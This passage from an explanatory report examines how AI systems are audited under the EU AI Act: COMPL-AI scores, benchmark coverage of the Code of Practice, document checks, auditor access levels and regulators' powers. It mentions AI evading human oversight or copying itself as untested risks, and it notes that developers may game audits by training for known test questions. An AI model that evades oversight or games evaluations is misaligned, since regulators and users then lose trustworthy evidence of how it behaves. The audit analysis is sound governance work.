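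Finally, someone has to set the threshold for compliance. Guldimann and colleagues accept that they can't draw conclusions about compliance from their scores until standards exist. In their tests, a watermarking scheme scores zero if it wrongly flags more than 1% of human-written texts, because such mistakes could lead to false accusations of plagiarism. That limit seems sensible, but the researchers chose it themselves, since the law doesn't set one.

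Their averages also hide failures. Yi-34B correctly denied being human in only 36% of 74 questions, yet it got 0.75 overall. Llama 2-7B was right in 93% and got 0.72. The researchers used simple averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But a provider can't make up for breaching one duty by doing well on another. (Yi-34B's provider might still meet the duty to disclose with a clear notice on the screen, whatever the model answers.)

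Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because the developers had published too little about training and data. Benchmark scores mattered less to this conclusion. It was also premature, since the duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

### How much of the Code the usual benchmarks cover

COMPL-AI reuses benchmarks designed for other purposes. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well such benchmarks cover the Code of Practice, which lists abilities and tendencies that may lead to systemic risk. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies it tests. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

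More than half of the questions were about models' tendency to make things up. Only 31 were about offensive hacking, 17 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and five about autonomy. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

The large numbers are less impressive than they look. The biggest benchmark, MMLU, consists of exam questions, and wrong answers are labelled as made up even if the model didn't know the answer. About 96% of the questions on discrimination came from a single benchmark, BBQ, which COMPL-AI also uses.

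Prandi and colleagues' result shows that a provider could do very well on the best-known public benchmarks without producing any evidence on loss of control, one of the four risks that the Code requires it to consider. The zeros are not evidence that nobody tests for dangerous abilities, because the study left out coding benchmarks and a specialised biosecurity test that its own survey lists and that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

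### Checks of documents and checks of the model

For high-risk systems, the list of checks that Buscemi and colleagues drew up is more complete than COMPL-AI, and it relies much less on measurement. It breaks 11 requirements into 48 parts and assigns 66 checks to them. Only 13 are tests, and the other 53 are controls, which examine procedures, documents and safeguards:

| Requirement | Controls | Tests | Example of a check |
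|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 2 | 5 | The provider has tested the system under extreme loads |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 | Standardised documentation of the model exists |
| Fairness | 3 | 2 | Fairness metrics are in use across protected groups |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 | A logging system is in place |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 | Stored data is encrypted |
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 | An operator can take control at any time |
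| Five other areas, such as risk management | 23 | 3 | The provider has a plan for monitoring after sale |

The last row combines societal and environmental well-being, accountability, quality management, risk management and technical documentation.

Amsterdam's welfare model would have passed the fairness check in the table simply because the city applied a fairness metric across groups.

Buscemi and colleagues tried their list on a system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. Under fairness in data, they recorded that the developers had balanced the attack data to make detection performance representative. Balancing the data is good engineering, but here it has nothing to do with discrimination between people. The published results describe what the developers do or should do and include no measured values, not even a detection rate.

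Document checks are still necessary because the Act requires documentation, logs and a quality management system, which an assessor can only check by looking at them. But a provider could pass most of the list without anyone outside the company running the model.

### What an auditor can learn with more access

An outsider who wants to run the model may get very different kinds of access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels. For a hiring tool, the three main ones would work roughly like this:

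| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Change the names on thousands of CVs and compare the answers | Why the answers differ, and what happens with CVs she didn't think of |
| The model's internals ("white-box") | Find the internal signals linked to gender, calculate which inputs would cause a failure, and train a copy further to bring out hidden abilities | Where the training data came from and how employers use the tool |
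| Data, documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read the training data, instructions and internal test results, and ask the engineers about them | How the model behaves, unless she can also run it |

Queries are a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random queries have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate how small changes to the input would move the model towards a failure, as with the slopes in the loan example, and search in that direction.

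Casper and colleagues add that if a company knows the queries in advance, it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who can only query the model also can't tell whether a harmless answer comes from the model itself or from a filter applied afterward. This matters to any company that wants to use the model without the filter.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should get at least query access, because it provides evidence of how the actual system behaves. Documents may be out of date or describe a different version. The two positions are compatible, because an auditor needs queries to see what a model does and other kinds of access to look for what the queries missed.

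Outside testers can often only query a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to the most advanced systems depends on the developer's discretion, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that competition is leading companies to restrict access further.

The Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which is another open term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. The first, queries and minimal information, might be enough for a minor update, though someone would still have to decide which updates are minor. The second, some access to the model's internals and substantial information, might be needed for a model with much greater abilities. The third is full access to the model and comprehensive information.

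### What access the Act gives

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical investigator limited to querying a system as an outside regulator who is called in after an incident and needs the developer's cooperation for anything more. The Act lets some regulators demand that cooperation.

The Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Detailed rules on this took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft would have let the Commission demand much more than the ability to query a model, including access to its weights (the fitted numbers) and the infrastructure that hosts it.

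For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the documentation and the training and test data. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. As the loan example showed, source code reveals little about a learned model. The article doesn't mention the fitted numbers, though authorities may be able to get those under their general powers to investigate products.

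Notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before sale, have clearer rights. Under Annex VII, they get full access to the training and test data and can require further tests. If all other reasonable means have failed, they can also get the trained model and its parameters.

But among the systems listed in Annex III, notified bodies have a role only for biometric ones. Providers assess the other systems themselves, including those for hiring, education and public benefits. Verma and colleagues wrongly list these three among the systems that notified bodies evaluate.

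### When the provider assesses itself

Self-assessment has one advantage, which is that a company that trained its own model has all three kinds of access and knows where the problems are likely to be. But the company also has the strongest interest in passing. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders don't regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely publish the results. An authority can check the assessment later, but by then the system may have affected thousands of people.

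The advantage shrinks when the provider rents its model from another company. The software company behind the insurance agent has its own instructions and logs, but it can only send queries to the language model that chooses the risk class. It therefore has to vouch for a system whose most important part it can examine only from outside. The model's developer could examine the model properly, but may know nothing about insurance.

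### The case for an imperfect public test

COMPL-AI is useful despite these limits. In 2024, it was the only public set of tests tied to the Act. Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI* quotes a Commission spokesperson who welcomed it as a "first step" towards technical requirements. Anyone can run the tests, see how they work and object to them, which isn't true of a provider's private assessment. The attempt also revealed that nobody had a good test for explainability, and researchers can now work on that.

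A test can be too weak to prove compliance and still help an authority decide which systems to inspect. Suppose 20 of 100 systems break the rules, and a test flags 60% of those and 10% of the others. It flags 20 systems, 12 of which break the rules. An authority with time for 20 inspections would find all 12 by inspecting the flagged systems, compared with about four if it chose at random. But eight of the 80 systems that passed would also be breaking the rules, so a provider shouldn't be able to use a pass as proof of compliance.

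Regulators can also learn from shared tests. Buscemi and colleagues warn that without them, organisations and member states may turn the same duty into quite different checks, with results that can't be compared. They suggest using a common list in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision. If several authorities found that a benchmark missed problems that later came to light, they could replace it.

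This works only if authorities treat the tests as provisional. Once a public score helps sell a model, developers have a reason to train for the test, and the questions may end up in the training data anyway. COMPL-AI's makers are replacing benchmarks partly for this reason. The AI Office could keep some questions secret, but then outsiders could not check whether those questions measure what the law requires.
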